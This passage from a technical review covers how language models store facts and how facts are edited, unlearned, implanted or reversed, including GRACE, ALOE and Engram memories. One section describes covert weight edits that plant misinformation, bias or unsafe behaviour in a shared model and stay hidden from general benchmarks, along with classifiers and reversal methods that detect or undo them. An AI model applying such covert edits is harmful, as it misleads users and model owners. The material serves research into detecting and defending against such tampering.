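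This push may have little to do with belief. Slocum and colleagues weakened it by mixing in more web text, and the model still believed the claims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in other text also affected belief scores, so the push and the belief may not be fully separable.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) suggests that a model can believe a claim that isn't stored in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, putting the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. They then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after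 training on 10,000.

These new claims are only in the prompt, not in the trained weights. Training changed how the model treats whatever is in the tag. On some tests of related reasoning, the results were close to those from training a separate model on each claim, though the model abandoned the beliefs more easily when challenged.

To check whether the model internally represented the claims as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates which words a middle-layer activation would lead the model to produce. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the tag held a false claim. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for the false claims as for true ones. A separate model trained on documents about one claim showed the same pattern for that claim but still represented other false claims as false. These results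 are evidence about how the model processes a claim, but they don't prove that it believes the claim or show which weights are responsible.

Document training could still help with that question, because it produces two models that differ in a known belief. Researchers could add the LoRA changes to the original model one group of layers at a time and see which groups produce the belief. If one group made the model give the false cake temperature and another made it hold to that answer when challenged, that would be evidence about which layers each part of the belief depends on.

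## Deleting a fact and checking that it is gone

When a model has learned someone's phone number, its owner wants the number removed, so that nobody can recover it by rewording the question or training the model a little further. Researchers call this unlearning. Removing the old answer may be unnecessary for an edit that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, as long as the model stops giving that answer. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as training without the data, but retraining a large model for every deletion would cost too much.

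*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) found that facts "deleted" from GPT-J with ROME could still be recovered 38 percent of the time. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly altered them. The methods mostly stopped the model from using these vectors, and testing only the model's answers can't reveal that the vectors are still there.

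### Editing the layers that look a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for using localization to guide deletion. Like Meng and colleagues, it divides the recall of a fact into two stages. MLP layers first add attributes, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the subject's vector, and later components turn the attribute into an answer. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, so it may favour the second stage. Editing only the second stage could leave the sport in the athlete's vector, and the model might still use it to answer a different kind of question.

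To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues used facts about 1,567 athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B, and from layer 2 to layer 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for that dataset they corrupted one path through the model at a time, first to find the components that act directly on the answer, and then the MLP layers that most influence those components.

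They fine-tuned only the chosen parts, while training the model to keep other facts and predict ordinary text. In some tasks, they taught the model a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, or changed 16 or 64 of its CounterFact answers. In another, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. For that task, the table shows how often the model still gave the right sport and how it scored on MMLU. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

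| Edited parts | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After the edit guided by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still picked it out of four options 77 percent of the time, so the fact was clearly still present. The lookup edit carried over to multiple choice far better, but so did editing the whole model, which lowered MMLU scores slightly more. The random edit is a poor comparison because it failed even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which parts they edited, but in the editing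 tasks they used the rate they had tuned for causal tracing on the random parts.

Even the lookup edit may not have erased the fact. A model that had lost the information would guess the right sport about 25 percent of the time. A score of 11 percent suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid "basketball".

The lookup edit had its largest advantage when Guo and colleagues gave selected athletes a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often after the lookup edit than after any other edit. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so any recovery suggests that the old information was still there. Retraining recovered as much as 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing,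 compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. But random edits and edits to the whole model were competitive on this test. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7 percent, so the test couldn't be used to compare the methods there.

Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, they could still recover the true sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. They were least accurate after lookup edits. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

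This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed far from tracing peaks. An edit at almost any layer can override a fact, but an edit made after the fact enters the residual stream does not delete it, because the fact can still be read from earlier layers. Guo and colleagues also agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, since editing the parts it selected often worked no better than editing the whole model. They have strong evidence that editing lookup layers works better than editing the parts selected by tracing, but weaker evidence that it works better than editing the whole model.

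### Deleting facts from a known place

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed the uncertainty about where the facts were. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on 90 percent of the questions. The result is the model that perfect unlearning should return to.
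2. Choose 10 percent of the MLP value vectors at random, and train only those on the remaining questions. The new facts must then depend on changes to these vectors.
3. Unlearn the new facts twice, once by changing only these vectors and once by changing only a different random 10 percent.

Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods and scored the trade-off between forgetting the new facts and keeping the rest. Unlearning in the right place was never significantly better than unlearning in the wrong place (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO, one of the four methods, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.619 in the right place and 0.625 in the wrong one. They also trained each set of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, and the wrong set did this about as well as the right one.

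This is strong evidence that a fact does not have to be deleted where it is stored. But Lee and colleagues did not retrain the models afterwards to see whether the facts returned, so edits made elsewhere may have hidden the facts less permanently than edits made where they are stored.

*LACUNA* includes such a test. It plants the personal data of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The people are divided into six groups, and each group's data can change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. The benchmark then scores how precisely an unlearning method targets the right weights. The score is the probability that a weight assigned to the deleted data looks more altered than one not assigned to it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and a method given the right weights scored 0.915.

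After further training on other people's data, the informed method also leaked the fewest deleted email addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, another method that first locates the weights to edit, leaked many. However, SimNPO resisted leaking numerical data, such as phone numbers, as well as the informed method did. The informed method used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come entirely from where it edits. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same but didn't test for relearning. Combining their comparison with the leak test in *LACUNA* would show whether deleting in the right place makes a deletion last.

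Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also found that where a fact was stored was a poor guide to where to edit it. They planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its main weights or in a LoRA adapter, and built a score that distinguished the two locations almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of 36 facts, regardless of where they were stored, so the storage location matched the better place to edit for only 17 of them.

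The second figure largely follows from the first. If half of the facts were in each place, as the paired design suggests, a tool that nearly always works better than the other will match where a fact is stored about half the time. So knowing the location didn't help in choosing between these two tools, but it might still help in choosing between equally effective ones.

Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which MLP columns to edit. Their own method predicts the effect of the planned update on each column:

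score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R and P are the predicted harm to knowledge and behaviour that should stay, N is the predicted change on neutral material, and ε is a small constant. In the main comparison, this method, with an option to revise the choice of columns during training, beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007 under two unlearning objectives. It beat selecting the columns that seemed to store the facts by 0.033 and 0.162, so random selection also did better than selecting those columns.

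One recent result favours tracing as a guide to which MLP layers to edit. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) deleted knowledge about particular people from multimodal models. Editing the MLP layers with the highest tracing scores caused substantial forgetting while preserving most other knowledge. Editing layers in the middle of the ranking caused too little forgetting, and editing the lowest-ranked or random layers caused forgetting only when the model also lost knowledge it should have kept. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, but editing it caused very little forgetting, so someone who followed only the tracing peaks might have edited the wrong component.

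### Edits the owner doesn't know about

Someone could also edit a model to insert a false fact and then share the altered model. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested edits that introduce misinformation, bias or unsafe behaviour. As in MQuAKE, the edits usually controlled answers to direct questions but had much less effect on questions that combined several facts. In Llama-3-8B, ROME raised the share of answers that fitted the false fact from 22 to 99 percent on direct questions, but only from 16 to 21 percent on questions that combined facts. False claims about common knowledge were easier to insert than those about obscure subjects.

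Mao and colleagues conclude that such edits are hard to notice because they hardly change scores on general tests. Five ROME edits changed the scores on four such tests by less than three percentage points. But ROME's specificity on the benchmark's own questions was only 42 percent, so checking many individual facts could have raised suspicion.

The more capable models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, adopted false facts at least as readily as GPT-3.5 and usually carried them further through several steps of reasoning. But these experiments put the false facts in the prompt, so the results don't show whether stronger models are more vulnerable to changes in their weights.

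Mao and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect edited facts. It recognized edits made with ROME and MEMIT with high accuracy, but such classifiers didn't generalize well to editing methods missing from their training data.

### Reading an edit from the weights

An owner who still has the original model file can find any edit by comparing it with the edited model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked what can be learned from the edited model alone, starting with ROME's rank-one edits.

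Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope, a method for reading an edit. They put the edited matrix into the model, feed the model five meaningless new tokens, and train other weights in a single layer until the model outputs the object that the edit introduced, which would be "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower edit. They trained on 600 edited matrices with known objects and tested on new ones, including edits to kinds of relation that weren't in the training set.

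To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix into rank-one terms, from the largest to the smallest (a singular value decomposition):

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

An edit has to be strong to change the answer, so it should dominate the first few terms. The researchers deleted the first k terms and kept the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the first term alone pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20 because the edit was spread over several terms. The percentages in the table use the best k up to 15 for each model.

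| Model | New object identified | New object identified, unseen relations | Old output restored | New object still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one, because deleting an edit can also delete part of the original matrix. Suppose the original matrix has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 10 to the 2. The edited matrix has 3 and 12 on its diagonal. Deleting its largest term, the 12, removes both the edit and the original 2, leaving 3 and 0.

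These results show that ROME edits can often be reversed without the original model, though less reliably on some models. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, write that weight edits are difficult to reverse this way. Other editors leave different traces. EditScope identified the new object for 91 percent of MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B and 66 percent of those to Mistral-7B, but for fewer than 3 percent of AlphaEdit edits. AlphaEdit makes its changes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so they don't stand out among the largest terms. Youssef and colleagues could still restore the old output after 81 percent of AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL and 64 percent of those to Llama 3 8B, but they had to delete 475 terms for the first and 2,162 for the second.

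EditScope also needs hundreds of sample edits to train on, and someone has to know which matrix to examine. Youssef and colleagues found one way to look for that matrix. They deleted between 0 and 15 terms and counted how many different continuations the model produced for unrelated text. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. In Llama 3 the difference was smaller, 1.84 compared with 1.36.

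Deleting whole terms removes useful edits along with harmful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo only chosen edits. They multiply each entry of the leading vectors u and v by its own number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers questions about the chosen facts roughly as it would with the leading terms deleted, while changing little at tokens other than the subject's last one.

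In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, deleting the leading terms preserved the model's output for only 21 percent of the edits that were supposed to stay. The selective method preserved 74 percent, though a baseline that re-edited the chosen facts preserved 85 percent. The selective method also requires that someone has already identified the unwanted edits.

### What a trace leaves unknown

An owner can use a readable trace to learn what someone added. EditScope might reveal that the new object is "Rome", and a simpler classifier can help identify the relation. When choosing among 30 relations, the classifier was right 65 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27 percent for Llama 3, while guessing would be right less than 4 percent of the time. Neither method identifies the subject, so the owner would still have to work out that the edit was about the Eiffel Tower.

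The trace reveals much less about the old fact. In the small example, the edited entry of 12 could be an original 2 with 10 added, or an original 5 with 7 added. The position of the edit also doesn't show where training had stored "Paris".

If deleting a few terms from the edited matrix brings back "Paris", the model must have kept enough information to produce that answer, so ROME had overridden the fact without erasing it. This fits the explanation that edits override facts, and helps explain why "deleted" facts can be recoverable. But "Paris" might come from the rest of the edited matrix or from other layers. To find out which, researchers would have to disable that matrix in the unedited model and check whether the model still answered "Paris".

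The restored output may be false. Youssef and colleagues count a reversal as successful if the model's next token matches the one it gave before the edit, whether or not that token was correct. When they asked GPT-2 XL which country National Highway 45 is in, it answered Georgia before the edit and Mexico after the reversal. So an owner who removes a suspicious edit still has to check the answer against a source outside the model.

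## Keeping edits in a memory that can be read and changed

An edit is hard to read out of a changed matrix because it is mixed with everything else the matrix does. An editor can instead store each correction as a separate entry, with a condition for when to use it. Someone can then list the edits, delete one and restore it later. The hard part is getting the condition right, since it should cover every rewording of the edited question and nothing else.

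### A key, a radius and a replacement

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attach such a store to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model gave the wrong answer. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output, trained with 100 steps of gradient descent to make the model give the right answer. The radius sets how close another activation must be to the key to trigger the same replacement.

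For each new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the key's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before. In models that write text, GRACE makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt. A GRACE entry applies completely or not at all, whereas a ROME edit adds a fraction of its change to every overlapping key.

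When a new edit arrives, GRACE follows one of three rules:

1. If the new activation is farther from the nearest key than that key's radius plus a default radius, GRACE adds a new entry with the default radius.
2. If it is closer and the wanted answer is the same, GRACE adds the default radius to the existing one.
3. If it is closer and the wanted answer is different, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

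Suppose activations have only two components and the default radius is 1. The first edit stores the key (3, 4) for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with a value that produces "Rome". The table shows what happens to four prompts as two more edits are made.

| Prompt | Activation | Distance from the key | After the first edit | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | (3, 4) | 0 | Rome | Rome | Rome |
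| A close rewording | (3.3, 4.4) | 0.5 | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| A distant rewording | (4.2, 4) | 1.2 | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Louvre's location | (3.9, 5.2) | 1.5 | Paris | Rome | Paris |

The distant rewording lies outside the radius, so the model still answers "Paris". The second edit corrects this by enlarging the radius to 2, but the larger circle also includes the Louvre. The third edit restores the Louvre by giving it its own entry and shrinking both radii to 0.75, which leaves the distant rewording outside again. A radius between 1.2 and 1.5 would have included the rewording and excluded the Louvre, but GRACE's rules don't produce one here.

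Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 edits in a row to T5, a small question-answering model. Its score on the edited questions (F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer) rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while its score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. GRACE stored these edits in 137 entries. In GPT-2 XL, 1,392 corrections to invented biographical details took 1,341 entries, because almost every correction was a different sentence. Perplexity on the corrected sentences fell from 132.7 to 7.1, and on ordinary web text it stayed at about 16. After ROME made the same corrections, perplexity was 103.8 on the corrected sentences and 30.3 on web text.

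The store therefore avoids most of the damage from repeated weight edits, but its edits can fail when a prompt is reworded. In the QAEdit tests, GRACE's score fell sharply when the prompt included task instructions, probably because the instructions moved many activations outside the radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues also point out that GRACE changes each behaviour in isolation. If an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

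"Aging with GRACE" reports better generalization from the middle layers of T5 than from the first or last ones. GRACE works best where different wordings of a question produce similar activations. A layer can have this property without storing the answer, so the result is not evidence that the middle layers store the facts.

### Learning when an edit should apply

Ordinary activations are a poor guide to whether two prompts ask the same thing. The editor in *ALOE* (September 2026) learns a better one. It leaves the MLP matrix W as it is and adds a gated term for each edit, so that with a single edit the layer's output for h is

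Wh + g·u, with g = φ(α(v·h̄ − τ))

The vector u carries the new fact, and v determines which values of h activate the edit. The vector h̄ is h scaled to length 1, τ is a threshold, α sets how sharply the gate opens, and φ is an S-shaped function that is exactly zero for low enough inputs. With α = 10 and τ = 0.5, a match v·h̄ of 0.8 gives a gate of 0.95, a match of 0.3 gives 0.12, and a match of −0.2 gives zero.

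ALOE learns its addresses from rewordings that should open the gate and from prompts that should not. The hardest prompts to exclude have the same subject but ask something else, such as who designed the Eiffel Tower. When tested on matching rewordings to the right request among others about the same subject, trained addresses succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for raw activations. After this training, ALOE adjusts the addresses using activations recorded while the model writes its own text. Leaving out this adjustment lowered edit success by 55 percentage points.

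On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each given 839 to 1,301 edits, edit success ranged from 0.955 to 0.999 and specificity from 0.981 to 1.000.

The gates also show why ALOE generalizes poorly. In 256 cases from Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate was 0.860 on the original requests and 0.057 on rewordings. Most rewordings did not open the gate, so a better u would not have helped them. With ROME, it is harder to tell whether an edit failed to reach a prompt or reached it and had too little effect. ALOE was designed to select edits by meaning, but its addresses still depend heavily on wording. GRACE generalized even less in the same comparison, scoring at most 0.011 on Qwen3-8B.

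### A table indexed by words

GRACE and ALOE add a memory to a finished model. Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, includes one from the start of training. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works at each token:

1. Take the last two tokens and the last three. If "Eiffel" is a single token, the sequences at "Tower" are "Eiffel Tower" and "the Eiffel Tower".
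2. Turn each sequence into eight row numbers with fixed arithmetic rules (hash functions), and fetch those rows from tables of vectors. Different sequences can share a row, but are unlikely to share all eight.
3. Join the rows into one vector, and compute a value and a key from it with two trained matrices.
4. Compare the key with the residual stream to get a gate between 0 and 1. Multiply the value by the gate and, after a small further adjustment, add the result to the residual stream.

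The text alone determines which rows the model fetches, so anyone can compute their addresses without running the model. The gate can then suppress a row that doesn't fit the context. Training fills the tables along with the other weights, and nobody assigns a fact to a row.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables, and then switched the tables off. The model kept 81 to 93 percent of its performance on reading comprehension but only 29 to 44 percent on tests of factual knowledge. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge. But they acknowledge that part of the loss may come from the sudden change, because the model had never worked without its tables in training. Disabling an equally large part of the other weights would be a useful comparison.

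In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) wrote individual facts about users into small models of this kind. Writing each fact changed about 16 rows. In one example that Li traced, the model's activations changed only at the token that completed the chosen sequence. On text unrelated to the facts, the row edits raised the model's error by an average of 0.00005 bits per byte, whereas training a LoRA adapter on the same facts raised it by 1.784.

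### Editing the table

In October 2026, Cai, Wei and colleagues adapted fact editing to such tables in *EngramEdit*. They tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite rather than DeepSeek's model. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its tables. It looks up the last two, three and four tokens and averages the resulting vectors with the current token's vector before the first layer, without a gate.

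For each edit, the model first writes four rewordings of the statement, which vary the words just before the subject. As in ROME, gradient descent then finds a vector δ that produces the new answer when added at the subject's last token, here for all the wordings at once. The last step divides δ among the table entries that those wordings use:

minimize ‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A shows which token sequences appear in one wording. Each row of U is the change uⱼ to one sequence's vector, and each row of B is the δ required for one wording. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common sequences because they also occur in unrelated text.

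With Cai and colleagues' settings, and sequences too rare to get an extra penalty, λ is 0.41 for two tokens, 0.11 for three and 0.06 for four. Solving the formula gives the following shares of δ.

| Sequence | One wording | Five wordings that share only the two-token sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 8% | 31% |
| Three tokens | 31% | 23% |
| Four tokens | 57% | 43% |
| Not written | 3% | 3% |

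Editing with a single wording of the fact puts most of the change under "of the Eiffel Tower", a phrase that a reworded question can easily leave out. Using five wordings puts more of the change under "Eiffel Tower", which nearly every question about the tower contains. The table below gives results in percent after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. MoEEdit is a method related to MEMIT for models that, like this one, use only some of their MLP parts for each token.

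| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning MLP weights | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning table entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning table entries, with rewordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit without rewordings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Plain fine-tuning of the subject's table entries preserves specificity just as well, so this result is due more to the table than to the editing method. The rewordings raise generalization by 22 points for EngramEdit and by about 32 for fine-tuning of table entries. As usual on CounterFact, these scores only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers. On zsRE, edit success was 97.3 percent and generalization was 93.7 percent, measured with teacher forcing, while specificity fell from 41.6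 to 38.3 percent.

The reasoning test used answers that the model wrote itself. EngramEdit and the strongest alternative, fine-tuning the MLP weights, gave these percentages of correct answers on 3,000 questions from MQuAKE.

| Facts in the chain | EngramEdit, direct answer | Fine-tuning, direct answer | EngramEdit, written reasoning | Fine-tuning, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 9.5 | 7.9 | 36.9 | 12.6 |
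| Three | 2.8 | 2.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Four | 5.5 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 9.7 |

How the table works helps explain why written reasoning matters so much. In the WALL-E example, the question never names the University of Glasgow. Unless the model writes that name, the sequences that the table stores the university's new location under never occur, and the edit can't take effect. Even with written reasoning, most answers were wrong.

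### What removing an entry shows

EngramEdit stores each change separately from the trained table, under the exact token sequence it applies to. An owner can therefore read which phrases someone edited, which is more than EditScope could recover from a ROME edit. The stored change is still a vector, though, so the owner can't tell from the phrase "Eiffel Tower" that the new answer is "Rome".

Cai and colleagues tested whether the entries cause the new answers. In a model with 2,000 edits and 9,253 changed entries, they took 5,850 prompts on which the model favoured the new answer. For each prompt, they switched off the changes belonging to its fact, fewer than five on average, and restored them afterwards. The model stopped favouring the new answer on 5,228 prompts. Switching off the same number of changes belonging to other facts had this effect on none of them. The model still favoured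 the new answer on the other 622 prompts, about 11 percent, which is close to the share on which the unedited model already favoured it.

This is excellent evidence for the control claim, and it includes a comparison that most work on weight edits lacks. The addresses also help explain failures. Only 2 percent of rewordings contained none of the sequences changed for their fact, but they accounted for half of the failures to generalize. Of the 567 questions about other subjects that the model newly got wrong, 80 percent contained sequences changed only for other edits. This can happen because an edit to "University of Glasgow" may also change the entry for "of Glasgow". After 5,000 edits, 48 of the 49 failed edits shared a sequence with another edit. An owner could check for such overlaps before making an edit.

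The removal test is much weaker evidence about the original fact. It switched off only the changes and left the trained vectors active. As with ROME, the search for δ could have succeeded whether or not the trained entry for "Eiffel Tower" held "Paris". To find out whether it did, researchers would have to set that entry to zero in the unedited model and ask where the tower is. Cheng and colleagues switched off entire tables, which shows that many facts depend on the tables but not which entry any one fact depends on.

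As a comparison, Li wrote a fact into the wrong layer's table and found that it had no effect. This supports a claim about where the edit works. But each layer reads its table through its own trained matrices, so a vector suited to one layer may be unreadable in another.

We also can't learn much from an entry's address about how later layers use its contents. Li's row edits were enough for direct questions, but for indirect ones Li added a LoRA adapter, trained on other users' facts and shared by everyone. Accuracy on indirect questions was on average 5.6 times as high with the shared adapter as with a separate adapter for each user. So the ability to reason from a fact came largely from outside the entry that stored it.

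A model's ordinary weights can also hold much of what a table holds. Cheng and colleagues' model with Engram scored 50.7 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and an equally large model without Engram scored 48.8 percent. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, added a similar memory to small models trained on old Polish texts. A model with 16 million parameters and a memory of about the same size predicted text as well as an ordinary model 1.34 times as large. For models with 107 to 349 million parameters, the factor was between 1.16 and 1.20. Kocur's comparison measures prediction in general, not recall of facts, but it suggests that a table partly replaces ordinary weights.

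An EngramEdit edit inevitably leaves one copy of the old fact about the Eiffel Tower unchanged. If someone asks for the most famous landmark in Paris, the question doesn't trigger the edit, as with ROME, because it contains none of the sequences that end in the tower's name. The edited model will begin its answer exactly as the original did, unless another edit changed one of the question's sequences.
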